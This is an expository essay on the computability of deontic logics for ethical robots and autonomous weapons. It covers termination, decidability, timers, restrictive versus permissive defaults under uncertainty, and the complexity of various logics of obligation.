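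Most of these proposals rely on human review. Wang and colleagues suggest that the solver show a lawyer the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its answer, for the lawyer to accept or reject. For military systems, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement and mission plans into executable clauses that a legal officer reviews. For some classes of engagement, the machine could use force only after several designated officers had each done a separate legal check and allowed it.

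Review of this kind suits a code or a mission plan, which people can correct before anything happens. It is less suited to facts that arrive during operation. *CPUNeSy* (2026) warns that a model can misread a clinical note and still draw an inference from it that passes verification, and calls for expert review of decisions that affect patients. A robot on a night ward may have to read the note, find a proof and act before an expert is available.

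## The argument that an ethical reasoner must always terminate

If a robot has to act on a proof before anyone can help it, the proof has to exist by then. Some logicians conclude that such a robot needs a decidable logic. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The machine may act only on a verdict from its ethical reasoner.
2. The verdict must come before the moment for action has passed.
3. A sound and complete reasoner for an undecidable logic runs forever on some questions.
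4. Therefore the machine's logic must be decidable.

The premise about endless runs follows from the definitions. If a sound and complete reasoner stopped on every question, stopping without a proof would show that the conclusion does not follow, so the logic would be decidable after all.

Lyon and van Berkel name "correctness and termination" as one of three core demands on automated normative reasoning, together with transparency and explanations that people can inspect. They criticise a 2005 system for not meeting this demand. Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello had encoded a logic of choice and obligation in Athena, a proof environment that could verify a given proof. But they did not specify a proof search that was guaranteed to end, and a failed search gave the user no explanation.

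Lyon and van Berkel doubt that logical methods suit fast decisions, so meeting deadlines can hardly be their main reason for demanding termination. They want the reasoner to answer every question with a certificate that people can examine, either a proof or a counter-model.

Levesque and Brachman (1985) give an older version of the argument, in which the deadline matters more, in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*. A mathematician working on an open problem can leave a theorem prover running for months and redirect it if it seems stuck. A robot can't wait like this if it has to find out whether it is raining, or where its umbrella is, before it can act. If its reasoner gets stuck on a minor question, the robot stands still until a person steps in. Levesque and Brachman conclude that a reasoner used in this way must be dependable both in its answers and in the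 time it takes. Their example isn't about ethics, but the same problem could easily arise for a robot that has to reason about a patient's refusal before it can act.

Their standard is stricter than decidability, since they also reject full propositional logic as too slow in the worst case. They recommend restricting what the machine can express until it can reason quickly. An ordinary database is the extreme case, since it answers most questions by looking up the answer. But it cannot record that one of two patients has refused a drug without also recording which one.

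### Endless runs on questions nobody asks

The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. A complete reasoner for an undecidable logic never stops on some questions, but the machine may never be given any of them.

In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) present LogiKEy, a workbench that encodes deontic logics in higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as objects and is undecidable. They report that in their case studies this undecidability often does not hinder efficient experiments.

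Part of the explanation is that an undecidable logic can contain decidable fragments. Take the modal formula $\Box(p \land q)$. LogiKEy translates the claim that it holds in every world into

$$\forall w\, \forall v\, \big(\neg R(w,v) \lor (p(v) \land q(v))\big)$$

where $R(w,v)$ means that world $v$ is an alternative to world $w$. This formula belongs to the guarded fragment, in which, roughly speaking, a relation such as $R$ limits what each quantifier ranges over. Validity in that fragment is decidable, and the provers that Benzmüller and colleagues use can pass such problems to specialised solvers.

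A robot could therefore use an undecidable logic for its whole working life without meeting a question that makes its reasoning run forever. Its designers would have to keep its code and its questions within a decidable fragment and choose a prover that terminates on that fragment. Only the set of questions the machine will face has to be decidable, and that set may be much smaller than the whole logic.

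People who write the code by hand can check every formula before deployment. But if a language model translates clinical notes or orders into formulas during operation, the robot needs to check them as they arrive. The check only has to inspect a formula's form, so it always stops. The robot would still need some way to handle a formula that fails.

A designer who does not restrict the questions can only cite experience as evidence that the reasoner will finish. LogiKEy's users sit at a desk, where they can interrupt a prover and rephrase the problem. Levesque and Brachman granted that a robot might do all right on average, but objected that nobody could say what an average case was. Trials on a particular ward would provide a sample of cases, but the next case could still be different. Relying on experience is awkward for anyone who prefers proof to testing. Bringsjord and colleagues rejected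 a record of successful trials as grounds for trusting a robot's behaviour, and a record of prompt answers is the same kind of evidence.

### Decidable but late

Decidability guarantees only that an answer will come eventually, but a medic may need one in two seconds. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard showed in 2008 that deciding STIT logic with several agents is NEXPTIME-complete even without operators for obligation, so no program can decide all its formulas in polynomial time.

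Simpler logics reduce the problem without removing it. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) describes a logic for autonomous systems that face conflicting norms and unreliable information. Each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the decision whose violated norms have the lowest total weight. Under certain conditions, a program can translate this choice in polynomial time into weighted partial MaxSAT, a problem in which a solver must satisfy some clauses and minimize the total weight of the others it violates. An exhaustive search always finds the best solution eventually. But the problem is at least as hard as propositional satisfiability, so no known method is fast on every input.

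In *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, a reply to Levesque and Brachman, Doyle and Patil (1991) make the general point that whatever speed a system can guarantee, some task will require a faster response. They also object to judging a reasoner by its worst case. The harm a delay does and the value of the answer both depend on the circumstances. A two-second delay hardly matters in a decision about an evening pill, but it may matter a great deal in combat.

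Decidability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a timely verdict. Reasoning in many decidable logics takes too long in the worst case, and a reasoner for an undecidable logic may finish in time on every question that arises in practice.

### Adding a timer

A simple way to make any reasoner terminate is also to stop it after a fixed time and have it report "unknown". The reasoner is still sound, because every proof it finds is correct, but it is no longer complete. The premise about endless runs concerns complete reasoners, so it does not apply to this one.

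Levesque and Brachman considered using a timer in this way. They accepted that an unwarranted "unknown" is better than waiting forever and much less serious than a wrong "yes". They even suggested that the program might then reassess the question's importance and try again. But they called the timer a "pseudo-solution", because it guarantees an answer but not the right one.

They object that a timer changes what the answer means. The answers of a sound and complete reasoner depend only on what follows from the code and the facts, but with a timer they also depend on the order in which the program tries its rules, the speed of the processor and whatever else is running on it. So an overseer who understands the whole code still cannot predict what the robot will conclude.

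How serious this is depends on what the robot does with an "unknown". If it calls a nurse, the harm is an unnecessary call. If it treats "unknown" as permission, more actions become permissible when heat slows its processor, which no ethical code could justify.

For an undecidable logic that has a complete proof system, designers have no general way to calculate a time limit long enough that it never cuts off a proof. Suppose a program could compute, from the length of a question, a time within which the reasoner would find a proof if one existed. Anyone could then run the reasoner for that long and answer no if it had found nothing. This would be a decision procedure, which an undecidable logic cannot have.

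For a decidable logic, such a limit can be computed, because the running time of the decision procedure is one. This limit may be far longer than the deadline. In that case, this robot also needs a timer, and Levesque and Brachman's objection applies to it too.

### What decidability still adds

Even so, a decision procedure that finishes in time can do things that a timed search cannot, such as give a definite no. Lyon and van Berkel illustrate the value of this with an example. Yara has borrowed a hammer from Kai and promised to return it before noon. She knows that if she walks she will arrive in time. When asked whether she is obliged to walk, their program answers no and produces a counter-model, a situation in which she arrives before noon without walking, perhaps by bus. From the counter-model, she can see which further fact would change the answer. If she learns that walking is the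 only way to get there in time, the program proves that she ought to walk.

Decidability guarantees a "no" when a conclusion does not follow, but it does not guarantee a counter-model. Lyon and van Berkel's procedure provides one because it is designed to build a counter-model whenever its search for a proof fails. Bringsjord and colleagues also wanted a counter-model to back every claim that something is unprovable. In first-order logic this is not always possible in practice, because some conclusions that do not follow have only infinite counter-models, which a program that tries finite models one after another will never find.

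A definite no also lets a machine draw conclusions from the absence of a proof. Lyon and van Berkel count a choice as compliant if the code and the facts imply no duty to the contrary. Suppose Yara is considering taking the car, and the code and the facts imply no duty to leave it at home. Driving then complies. This reasoning is safe only if the program has established that no such duty follows. If it stopped searching after two seconds, a longer search might have found a proof that driving is forbidden.

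With a timer alone, "unknown" can mean two things. The code may leave the question open, as it does when the care robot has no information about whether the patient refused his dose, and the robot should then ask the patient. Or the code may settle the question but the reasoner ran out of time, in which case it needs more time or a faster method. A decision procedure can identify when the code leaves the question open by showing that neither the permission nor the prohibition follows.

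The other benefit is that designers can certify the robot's behaviour in advance. If they know the maximum number of steps the procedure can take on a code of a given size, they can calculate the longest possible wait on a given processor. At a billion rows a second, a truth table for 20 letters takes about a millisecond and one for 40 letters takes 18 minutes. Both tables belong to the same decidable logic, but the designers can promise a verdict within two seconds only for the first. To certify a machine, they need a bound that is shorter than the deadline.

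### What silence means under two rules

Whatever its logic, a machine may reach the deadline without a proof, because the facts are incomplete or because the search took too long. It then needs a rule for interpreting the silence. Two simple rules are possible:

- **The restrictive rule:** act only on a proof that the action is permitted.
- **The permissive rule:** act unless there is a proof that the action is forbidden.

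A machine under the restrictive rule looks for a proof of $Pg$, where $g$ is the statement that the machine performs the action. A machine under the permissive rule looks for a proof of $O \neg g$. The 2006 "provably permissible" rule is restrictive, and Lyon and van Berkel's compliance test is permissive.

If the reasoner is sound and its premises are true, a machine following the restrictive rule never performs a forbidden action, though it may refrain from a permitted one. Under the same assumptions, the permissive rule never blocks a permitted action but may let the machine perform a forbidden one.

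The argument for termination is therefore much stronger under the permissive rule than under the restrictive one. A machine under the restrictive rule can use an undecidable logic with a timer, since a slow search may make it miss some permitted actions but cannot make it take a forbidden one. Under the permissive rule, the machine takes a forbidden action whenever it fails to find the proof against it in time. A designer who chooses that rule has a strong reason to insist on a decision procedure that finishes before the deadline.

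Designers have generally chosen the restrictive rule for weapons that decide whether to fire. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan place a component called a governor between the system that plans a lethal response and the weapon. If the governor cannot confirm that the response is ethically permissible, it substitutes the "null response", and the weapon does not fire. It also notifies the planning system, so that it can plan again, and warns the operator.

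American policy contains a similar default. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapons, requires a system to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. A system that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. The clause is not specific to ethical reasoners. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it among the directive's requirements in March. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum in June ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

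The same default can be deadly in a machine whose job is to help. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where Bringsjord works, gives the example of a robot medic that normally treats wounded American soldiers. The robot is ordered to carry urgently needed medication to a nearby field hospital. On the way, it comes across a Marine with a fractured femur and must decide whether to delay its mission to help.

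Neither rule settles that question, because the robot has no neutral option. Driving on leaves the Marine, and stopping makes the patients at the hospital wait. The permissive rule lets the robot do either unless it can prove one of them forbidden. The restrictive rule lets it do neither until it has a proof, so in the meantime it stands in the road helping nobody. Someone has to choose the default beforehand, and that is a moral choice even if the default is to drive on because those were the orders.

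Suppose the robot stops and finds that the Marine could die from internal bleeding in his thigh without traction, a steady pull on the broken leg. But traction will cause him intense pain. Is the robot permitted to cause it?

Let $b$ mean that the bleeding could be fatal, $r$ that the Marine has refused treatment, and $t$ that the robot applies traction. A simple code might contain these two norms:

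$$(b \land \neg r) \to Pt \qquad\qquad r \to O \neg t$$

The robot knows $b$, but because of gunfire it did not hear whether the Marine refused. Neither $Pt$ nor $O \neg t$ follows. Under the restrictive rule the robot does nothing, and under the permissive rule it applies traction. A decision procedure that builds counter-models would give the robot two, one in which the Marine has refused and one in which he has not. By comparing them, the robot could identify the missing fact and, if the Marine is conscious, ask him about it. A reasoner that had run out of time would not show the robot which fact was missing.

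The table shows the error that each rule can produce when the reasoner is silent.

| Rule | What the machine does | Possible error of the weapon | Possible error of the medic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | holds back | a lawful target escapes | the Marine dies, although traction was permitted |
| Permissive | acts | it kills someone whom the code protects | the Marine suffers intense pain from treatment that he had refused |

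Holding back is often the safer error for the weapon, because nobody can take back a shot, but someone can usually order it later, after another look. The medic can't undo the harm of holding back. Overriding a refusal is a serious wrong, but the Marine survives and can complain about it.

A small calculation makes the comparison more precise. Let $q$ be the probability that the action is in fact forbidden, given that the reasoner is silent. Let $W$ be the harm of performing a forbidden action and $L$ the harm of holding back from a permitted one. Acting on silence then has an expected harm of $qW$, and holding back has an expected harm of $(1-q)L$. Acting is the better choice only if

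$$q < \frac{L}{L+W}$$

If killing a protected person is a hundred times as bad as letting a lawful target escape, the weapon should fire on silence only if $q$ is below 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. If letting the Marine die is a hundred times as bad as treating him against his will, the medic should act unless $q$ is above about 99 per cent. Doyle and Patil recommend this sort of assessment, which judges a reasoner by how useful its conclusions are rather than by its soundness, completeness or worst-case speed.

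Many people would reject the calculation for the weapon because an absolute ban on killing civilians cannot be weighed against a military gain. The probability $q$ is also hard to estimate. Designers cannot simply use the share of forbidden actions among all their trial cases, because silence is more likely in difficult cases. The same is true of Bringsjord's plan for the Rensselaer project, in which every decision goes through a very fast check in a simple logic, and the robot turns to richer logics only if that check reveals a need for deeper reasoning. A search that ran out of time at that stage would involve one of the hardest questions, and experience with routine cases is little help in estimating $q$ there.

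The opposite choice can also be better for either machine. A weapon that defends a field hospital against incoming missiles may have only seconds to act, and if it holds back, the patients die. The medic may be carrying a drug that would kill a patient who is allergic to it, and if it can't tell whether the patient is allergic, it should often wait. Designers therefore need to choose a rule for each kind of action rather than a single rule for the whole machine.

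## Which logics of obligation are decidable and what they cannot say

Several logics of obligation are decidable, but each has something it cannot express, such as general rules about people, joint action by a team, or a duty to do one thing or another. The table lists the main ones, roughly from easiest to hardest to decide.

| Logic | What it can express | Decidable? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
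| Defeasible deontic logic | rules with exceptions and priorities | yes | linear time |
| Input/output logic (four original systems) | conditional norms, kept apart from facts | yes | co-NP-complete |
| Lightweight deontic logic | conditional norms about single actions, and norms about norms | yes | NP-complete |
| STIT, one agent | what an agent brings about by choosing | yes | NP-complete |
| Standard deontic logic | obligations with any propositional content | yes | PSPACE-complete |
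| Propositional dynamic logic | effects of actions and of programs built from them | yes | EXPTIME-complete |
| STIT, two or more agents | what each of several agents brings about | yes | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Group STIT, three or more agents | what any group brings about jointly | no | semi-decidable |
| First-order deontic logic | obligations about all or some individuals | no | semi-decidable |

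In most rows, the last column gives the difficulty of testing satisfiability. For input/output logic, it instead gives the difficulty of deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of norms, and for defeasible deontic logic, the difficulty of computing everything that follows. For the two undecidable logics, it refers to testing validity. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly, such as a truth-table row that is a counter-model.

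Richard Ladner proved in 1977 that every modal logic between K, the weakest of the usual ones, and S4 is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Standard deontic logic is in that range, and Ladner's memory-saving method for K also works for standard deontic logic with a small change. Michael Fischer and Ladner showed in 1979 that propositional dynamic logic needs exponential time in the worst case, and Vaughan Pratt soon found a procedure that matches this bound. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) is the source for the two STIT entries, which concern STIT without obligations.

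Propositional dynamic logic has no operator for obligation either. Its basic statement $[\alpha]p$ means that $p$ holds after every way of carrying out the action $\alpha$. In 1988 John-Jules Meyer proposed adding a letter $V$ for "a violation has occurred" and calling $\alpha$ forbidden when $[\alpha]V$ is true. A designer can then check whether a whole sequence of steps is forbidden. But the logic has no way to represent who acts, which STIT adds.

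### Two searches side by side

Standard deontic logic has a complete proof system, so a program that searches through proofs will eventually find one for every valid formula. A second program can find a counter-model for every invalid formula, because the logic has the finite model property, which means that any formula false in some model is also false in a model with finitely many worlds. This program lists finite models by size, discards those in which some world has no ideal alternative, and evaluates the formula in the rest. Alternating between the two programs always produces an answer, because every formula has either a proof or a finite counter-model.

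Logicians often prove the finite model property by a method called filtration. For example, the rule $(d \land \neg r) \to Og$ from the care robot's code has seven subformulas: the rule itself, $d \land \neg r$, $d$, $\neg r$, $r$, $Og$ and $g$. Suppose the rule is true somewhere in an infinite model.

1. Merge all worlds in which exactly the same subformulas are true. At most $2^7 = 128$ merged worlds remain.
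2. Make one merged world an ideal alternative of another if this was so for some of the original worlds inside them.
3. Check that nothing has changed. If $Og$ was true in a world, it was true in every world merged with it, so $g$ still holds in all their ideal alternatives. If $Og$ was false, the ideal alternative without $g$ is still there.

Every merged world still has an ideal alternative, so the result is a model of the logic. Since the limit of 128 worlds depends only on the formula, a program could skip the proof search and inspect every model up to that size. This is impractical because there are $2^{16{,}384}$ ways to choose the ideal alternatives among 128 worlds. Ladner's method instead follows one chain of worlds at a time, and the chain never has to be longer than the nesting depth of the formula's operators.

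Ming Xu proved STIT decidable in a similar way, by building a large model from the proof system and filtering it. Yuko Murakami extended the result to STIT with obligations in 2004, long before Lyon and van Berkel found a proof search for it that always stops.

### A computer inside a formula

In first-order logic, a search for finite counter-models can miss invalid formulas, because some have only infinite counter-models. No other search can detect every invalid formula either. First-order formulas can describe a computer's entire run, so such a search would make it possible to decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

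The computer in question is a Turing machine, which has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite list of instructions. Let $t$ stand for moments and $x$ for cells, with $t'$ the next moment and $x'$ the next cell to the right. Let $S_q(t)$ mean that the machine is in state $q$ at $t$, $H(t,x)$ that its head is over cell $x$, and $C_1(t,x)$ that the cell contains a 1. The instruction "in state $q$, on reading 1, write 0, move right and go to state $p$" becomes

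$$\forall t\, \forall x\, \big(S_q(t) \land H(t,x) \land C_1(t,x) \to S_p(t') \land H(t',x') \land C_0(t',x)\big)$$

The other instructions translate in the same way. A few more formulas fix the starting tape, leave all other cells unchanged and keep different cells and moments apart. Let $M$ be all of these formulas joined by "and", and consider

$$M \to \exists t\, S_{\text{halt}}(t)$$

If the machine halts, every model of $M$ must reproduce its run step by step, so it contains a moment at which the machine has halted, and the formula is valid. If the machine runs forever, the endless run is a counter-model. A program that decided validity would therefore solve the halting problem.

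The construction works only if there is no limit on the number of moments. If the run can last at most a thousand steps, ordinary propositional letters can describe it, one for each combination of cell, symbol and moment. Stephen Cook found the first NP-complete problem by imitating Turing's reduction in propositional logic (Dick and Ken, *Desperately Seeking Integers*, 2018).

A hospital's code does not describe a Turing machine, so a designer can look for a smaller language that is decidable. *Undecidability of first-order modal and intuitionistic logics with two variables* (Rybakov and Shkatov, 2017) summarises which restrictions make first-order logic without modal operators decidable. The logic is decidable if it has only one-place predicates, such as "is a patient" or "has refused", but adding a single two-place predicate, such as "looks after", makes it undecidable. It is also decidable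 if formulas use at most two variables, but not if they can use three.

### How permission turns properties into relations

This suggests writing a hospital's code with one-place predicates only. Saul Kripke showed in 1962 that this does not help once the language contains modal operators. Rybakov and Shkatov (2024), in *Variations on the Kripke Trick*, retell the proof, which rests on one substitution. Wherever a formula contains a relation such as $N(y,x)$, "$y$ looks after $x$", replace it with

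$$P\,(A(y) \land B(x))$$

where $A$ and $B$ are any two properties. With $A$ for "is on call" and $B$ for "is awake", the new formula means that $y$ may be on call while $x$ is awake. It contains no two-place predicate, but it can hold of exactly the pairs for which the relation held.

Suppose Ana looks after Carl, Ben looks after Dina, and the model has one ideal alternative for each patient. In Carl's, only Carl is awake and only Ana is on call, and in Dina's, only Dina is awake and only Ben is on call. The permissions then match who looks after whom. For example, it is permitted that Ana be on call while Carl is awake, because this happens in one ideal alternative, but not that she be on call while Dina is awake, because this happens in neither.

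Kripke's proof translates first-order formulas with a two-place predicate into modal formulas with only one-place predicates. If the original formula is valid, so is its translation, because the translation is obtained by substitution. If the original has a counter-model, so does the translation, with one world for every object in the model, of which there may be infinitely many. A procedure for deciding the translated formulas would therefore also decide the originals, which is impossible. The theorem covers first-order versions of many modal logics, including standard deontic logic. Rybakov and Shkatov showed in 2017 that first-order standard deontic logic remains undecidable even with two variables and a single one-place predicate.

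That tiny language becomes decidable if each modal operator applies only to formulas with at most one free variable (one not bound by a quantifier inside the formula). A code may then contain $\forall x\, O\,C(x)$, "for each patient, it is obligatory that someone checks on that patient", but not Kripke's formula, which mentions two people inside one permission. So the code cannot express a norm about whether one patient may be moved while another is in surgery.

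Kripke's construction also fails if the designer fixes the alternatives in advance, as in the example of the two cyclists and their four worlds. Agadzhanian, Rybakov and Shkatov study this case in *Algorithmic complexity of monadic multimodal predicate logics with equality* (2023). With four fixed worlds, "is awake" becomes four ordinary predicates, one for each world, and "permitted" becomes a list of worlds joined by "or". The result is first-order logic with one-place predicates, which is decidable. But the designer has to specify the number of worlds. Rybakov and Shkatov show that if the code has to hold for any finite number of them, validity is not even semi-decidable.

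### When teams act together

Group STIT has no quantifiers, but it is undecidable too. It adds the statement $[J]p$, "the group $J$ sees to it that $p$", for every set $J$ of agents. Suppose a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a nurse each make a choice, and their three choices settle the outcome. Each world then corresponds to a triple $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$. The anaesthetist and the nurse together see to it that the patient is safe if, given their choices, the patient is safe whatever the surgeon chooses. To check this, one keeps $x_2$ and $x_3$ fixed and varies $x_1$, as for the quantifier $\forall x_1$.

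The other two pairs supply $\forall x_2$ and $\forall x_3$ in the same way. Statements about pairs in a team of three therefore behave much like first-order formulas with three variables, and three variables are enough for undecidability. Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, make this exact by translating S5³, an undecidable logic of three-dimensional grids, into group STIT with three agents. They also prove that no finite list of axioms, used with the standard rules, is complete for three-agent group STIT. Searching through finite models fails too, because there is a formula with four letters that is true only in infinite models (Schwarzentruber and Semmling 2014, *STIT is dangerously undecidable*).

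Schwarzentruber and Semmling also examined how much of the language a designer can keep without losing decidability, using statements with very little nesting about what groups do and can do. In one fragment, the designer can deny that something is possible but cannot state, within a possibility, that a group fails to see to something. The other fragment allows the second kind of negation but not the first. Both fragments are NP-complete for a fixed number of agents, but allowing both kinds of negation makes the logic undecidable. One sentence that needs both is "it is impossible for the nurses to see to it that the drug is ready without the surgeon seeing to it that the patient is prepared". This is an ordinary requirement for a hospital, so a designer could easily leave the decidable fragments by accident.

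Another option is to limit which groups the code can name. Herzig and Schwarzentruber show that satisfiability is NP-complete if every group contains the next smaller one, as in "the surgeon", "the surgeon and the anaesthetist" and "the whole team". Khaitovich reports in *Fixing Group STIT* (2023) that other sufficiently small families of groups also give decidable fragments, and observes that not every set of agents counts as a collective. A hospital could name only the teams on its rota, but then the code couldn't be used to assign responsibility to a pair of people from different teams who happened to be in the room together.

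### A ward with a list of patients

Quantifiers cause less trouble when the designer has a complete list of the individuals they range over. Suppose a ward has 20 patients. Let $D(x)$ mean that $x$ is due a dose, $R(x)$ that $x$ has refused it, and $G(x)$ that the robot gives it to $x$ now. The rule

$$\forall x\, \big((D(x) \land \neg R(x)) \to O\,G(x)\big)$$

then abbreviates 20 propositional rules, one for each patient. $D(\text{Carl})$ has no inner structure that the program needs to look at, so it is simply a letter. Replacing general rules with their instances in this way is called grounding, and the procedures for standard deontic logic can decide the result.

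On a ward of 20 patients, a rule about every pair of patients, for example that the robot must clean its gripper between touching $x$ and touching $y$, becomes $20 \times 20 = 400$ rules, including 20 that pair a patient with himself. A rule about every three patients becomes 8,000. In general, a rule with $k$ quantifiers on a ward of $n$ people has $n^k$ instances. "There is" becomes a long "or", so if there are also 20 listed carers, "every patient has someone who looks after them" becomes 20 formulas with 20 possibilities each. These numbers are manageable for a ward, but in a hospital with 1,000 patients, a rule about every three patients has a billion instances.

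The designer needs the actual list, because knowing that every ward is finite is not enough. Rybakov and Shkatov discuss formulas that must hold in all finite domains. A program can try wards of one patient, then two, then three, and will eventually find any counter-example that exists. But no program can confirm every formula that has no counter-example. So a designer can verify that the code never permits a lethal dose on a ward of 20, or on any ward of up to 40, but has no general procedure for verifying this for wards of every size.

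Grounding also assumes that the same individuals exist in all ideal alternatives, but a duty to keep a bed free for whoever arrives next concerns someone who is not on the list of individuals. Times and doses have infinitely many values, so the designer has to round them to a finite set. These restrictions are tolerable in a hospital, because the admissions office knows who is on the ward. A battlefield has no such list, and the laws of war also protect civilians whom no sensor has detected.

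### Norms as pairs

Grounding leaves a propositional problem, which may still be hard. Input/output logic, introduced by David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre in 2000, makes it easier by keeping norms out of the formulas. It writes each norm as a pair $(A, X)$, meaning $X$ is obligatory when $A$ holds. The logic takes facts as input and gives obligations as output.

In the simplest system, a norm applies if the facts imply its condition, and whatever follows from the contents of the applicable norms is obligatory. A second system adds reasoning by cases. A third lets the program assume an obligation is fulfilled when deriving further ones, and a fourth combines both additions.

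Reasoning by cases matters when a robot has incomplete information. Suppose one norm, $(f, c)$, requires the robot to call the doctor if the patient has a fever, and another, $(b, c)$, requires the same if he is bleeding. The robot's information establishes that he has a fever or is bleeding, but not which. The simplest system yields no duty because the facts imply neither condition, while the second system reasons by cases and yields the duty to call.

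Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas (2023), in *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi*, proved that all four systems are co-NP-complete, which had been open for the third. They turn the question whether an obligation follows into a single propositional formula of polynomial size, which is unsatisfiable exactly when the obligation follows. For the second system, when the facts are consistent, one can write the formula with two copies of each letter. A plain letter describes what is the case, and a starred one what ought to be. In the example, the formula is

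$$(f \lor b) \land (f \to c^*) \land (b \to c^*) \land \neg c^*$$

The first part states the facts, the next two state the norms, and the last denies the duty to call. No row of the truth table makes all four parts true, so the duty follows.

Because a norm is a pair and not a formula, the code cannot contain norms about norms, such as "where smoking is forbidden, vaping must be forbidden too". If one applicable norm requires $X$ and another requires $\neg X$, their combined output is a contradiction, from which every obligation follows. Makinson and van der Torre later added constraints that deal with some of these conflicts.

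### Rules with exceptions

Defeasible deontic logic was designed for legal rules. A code in this logic consists of facts, rules, and priorities that determine which rule takes precedence when two conflict. A code for the care robot might look like this.

- Facts: $d$ (a dose is due) and $r$ (the patient has refused it).
- Rule 1: $d \Rightarrow_O g$. If a dose is due, the robot must normally give it.
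- Rule 2: $r \Rightarrow_O \neg g$. If the patient has refused, the robot must normally not give it.
- Priority: rule 2 beats rule 1.

The program first checks which rules' conditions hold, and both do. It then compares their conclusions, which conflict. Rule 2 has priority, so the program derives $O\neg g$ and rejects $Og$. This avoids a contradiction without adding "unless the patient has refused" to rule 1.

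If $r is not among the facts, the program finds that it cannot derive a refusal, because no rule leads to $r$ either. It then sets rule 2 aside and concludes $Og$. Standard deontic logic gave the robot no verdict when it had no information about a refusal, but this program gives one because an exception counts only if the program can derive it. This is convenient for a robot that has to act, but dangerous if the patient did refuse and the microphone missed it. A designer can guard against this by adding a rule that forbids the dose until the robot has asked.

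A program using defeasible logic derives a conclusion by checking the rules for and against it, without guessing. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) shows that the program can compute all conclusions in time proportional to the size of the set of rules.

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses the logic to constrain a motion planner. In the simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells to the opposite side. One rule forbids the centre cell, and another, with higher priority, permits it while a sign is green. The cube can turn the sign green by first visiting a yellow cell. A further rule uses a special operator for second-best duties to require that the cube stay out of the centre or, if it is already there, leave. Some rules contain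 a variable for the cell, so each stands for nine propositional rules.

A learned model predicted where each push would take the cube, and the planner discarded pushes that would break the rules. In 400 runs, this planner followed the rules 64.7 per cent of the time, 5.9 times as often as a planner without them. But it reached the goal in only 66.2 per cent of runs, while the planner without the rules almost always did. The logic hardly slowed the robot down, since a verdict took 16.6 milliseconds and planning each push took 12.5 seconds.

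Most of the violations came from errors in the cube's predicted position. With the true position instead, the figure rose to 93 per cent. The duty to leave the centre arose 129 times, and in 68 of these cases the cube wasn't in the centre at all. Some of the other violations depended on what the rule meant, which no choice of logic would settle. When Waldner and colleagues rescored the centre-cell rule alone, the planner obeyed it in 65.5 per cent of runs if no part of the cube was allowed to enter the cell, but in 94.8 per cent if only the middle of the cube counted.

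The logic achieves this speed by limiting what it can express. A rule can end in a single action or a ranked list of second-best duties, but not in a free choice, such as a duty to give the drug or call a doctor. The logic also can't reason by cases. Suppose one rule requires the robot to call the doctor if the patient has a fever, and another requires it to call if the patient is bleeding. If the robot knows only that the patient has a fever or is bleeding, neither rule applies, and the robot derives no duty to call.

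### Obligations about single actions

The logic that Engesser and Ciabattoni published in 2026 instead restricts the content of norms. An obligation or prohibition may concern only an atom, meaning a single letter or another norm, while facts and conditions can be any propositional formula. The logic allows $Og$ and an obligation to forbid something. It does not allow $O(g \land h)$, though a designer can write $Og \land Oh$ in its place. It also excludes $O(g \lor h)$, which no allowed formula can replace.

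The restriction removes every logical connection between different obligations. In standard deontic logic, an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it (Ross's paradox), and a program has to analyze the formulas inside the operators to find such implications. No such implication holds between $Og$ and $Oh$. Engesser and Ciabattoni also start from a weak logic by Brian Chellas, in which even $Og$ and $Fg$ ("$g$ is forbidden") can both be true. Any combination of truth values for these statements is therefore possible, which they prove by constructing a model with one world for each combination. The program can treat $Og$ and $Fg$ as two new propositional variables, unrelated to each other and to $g$, and use propositional logic for the rest.

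For a conditional norm, the designer writes $\mathbf{O}(g|d)$, meaning "given $d$, $g$ is obligatory", and the program treats this as another propositional letter. The program also adds the formula $(\mathbf{O}(g|d) \land d) \to Og$, so that the obligation takes effect when its condition holds. Since there is at most one such formula per conditional norm in the question, satisfiability is NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic, and validity is co-NP-complete.

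The logic tolerates a conflict between $Og$ and $Fg$, so it does not determine what to do about one. Engesser and Ciabattoni use weights to resolve such conflicts, and a variant of their example shows the calculation. A self-driving car hears an ambulance behind it and cannot rule out a cyclist on its right. It has two norms.

- Norm 1, weight 1: if you believe an emergency vehicle is approaching, move right.
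- Norm 2, weight 2: if you cannot rule out a cyclist on the right, do not move right.

Let $m$ mean that the car moves right, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ mean that it violates norm 1 and norm 2. Both conditions hold, so the car violates norm 1 exactly if it stays and norm 2 exactly if it moves. These become hard constraints, which the MaxSAT solver must satisfy:

$$v_1 \leftrightarrow \neg m \qquad\qquad v_2 \leftrightarrow m$$

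The soft constraints, which it may violate, are $\neg v_1$, with weight 1, and $\neg v_2$, with weight 2.

| Decision | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | Total weight of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | false | true | 2 |
| Stay | true | false | 1 |

The car stays still. If a camera then rules out a cyclist, the condition of norm 2 no longer holds, and its hard constraint becomes $\neg v_2$. Moving right then incurs no penalty, while staying still incurs a penalty of 1, so the car moves right.

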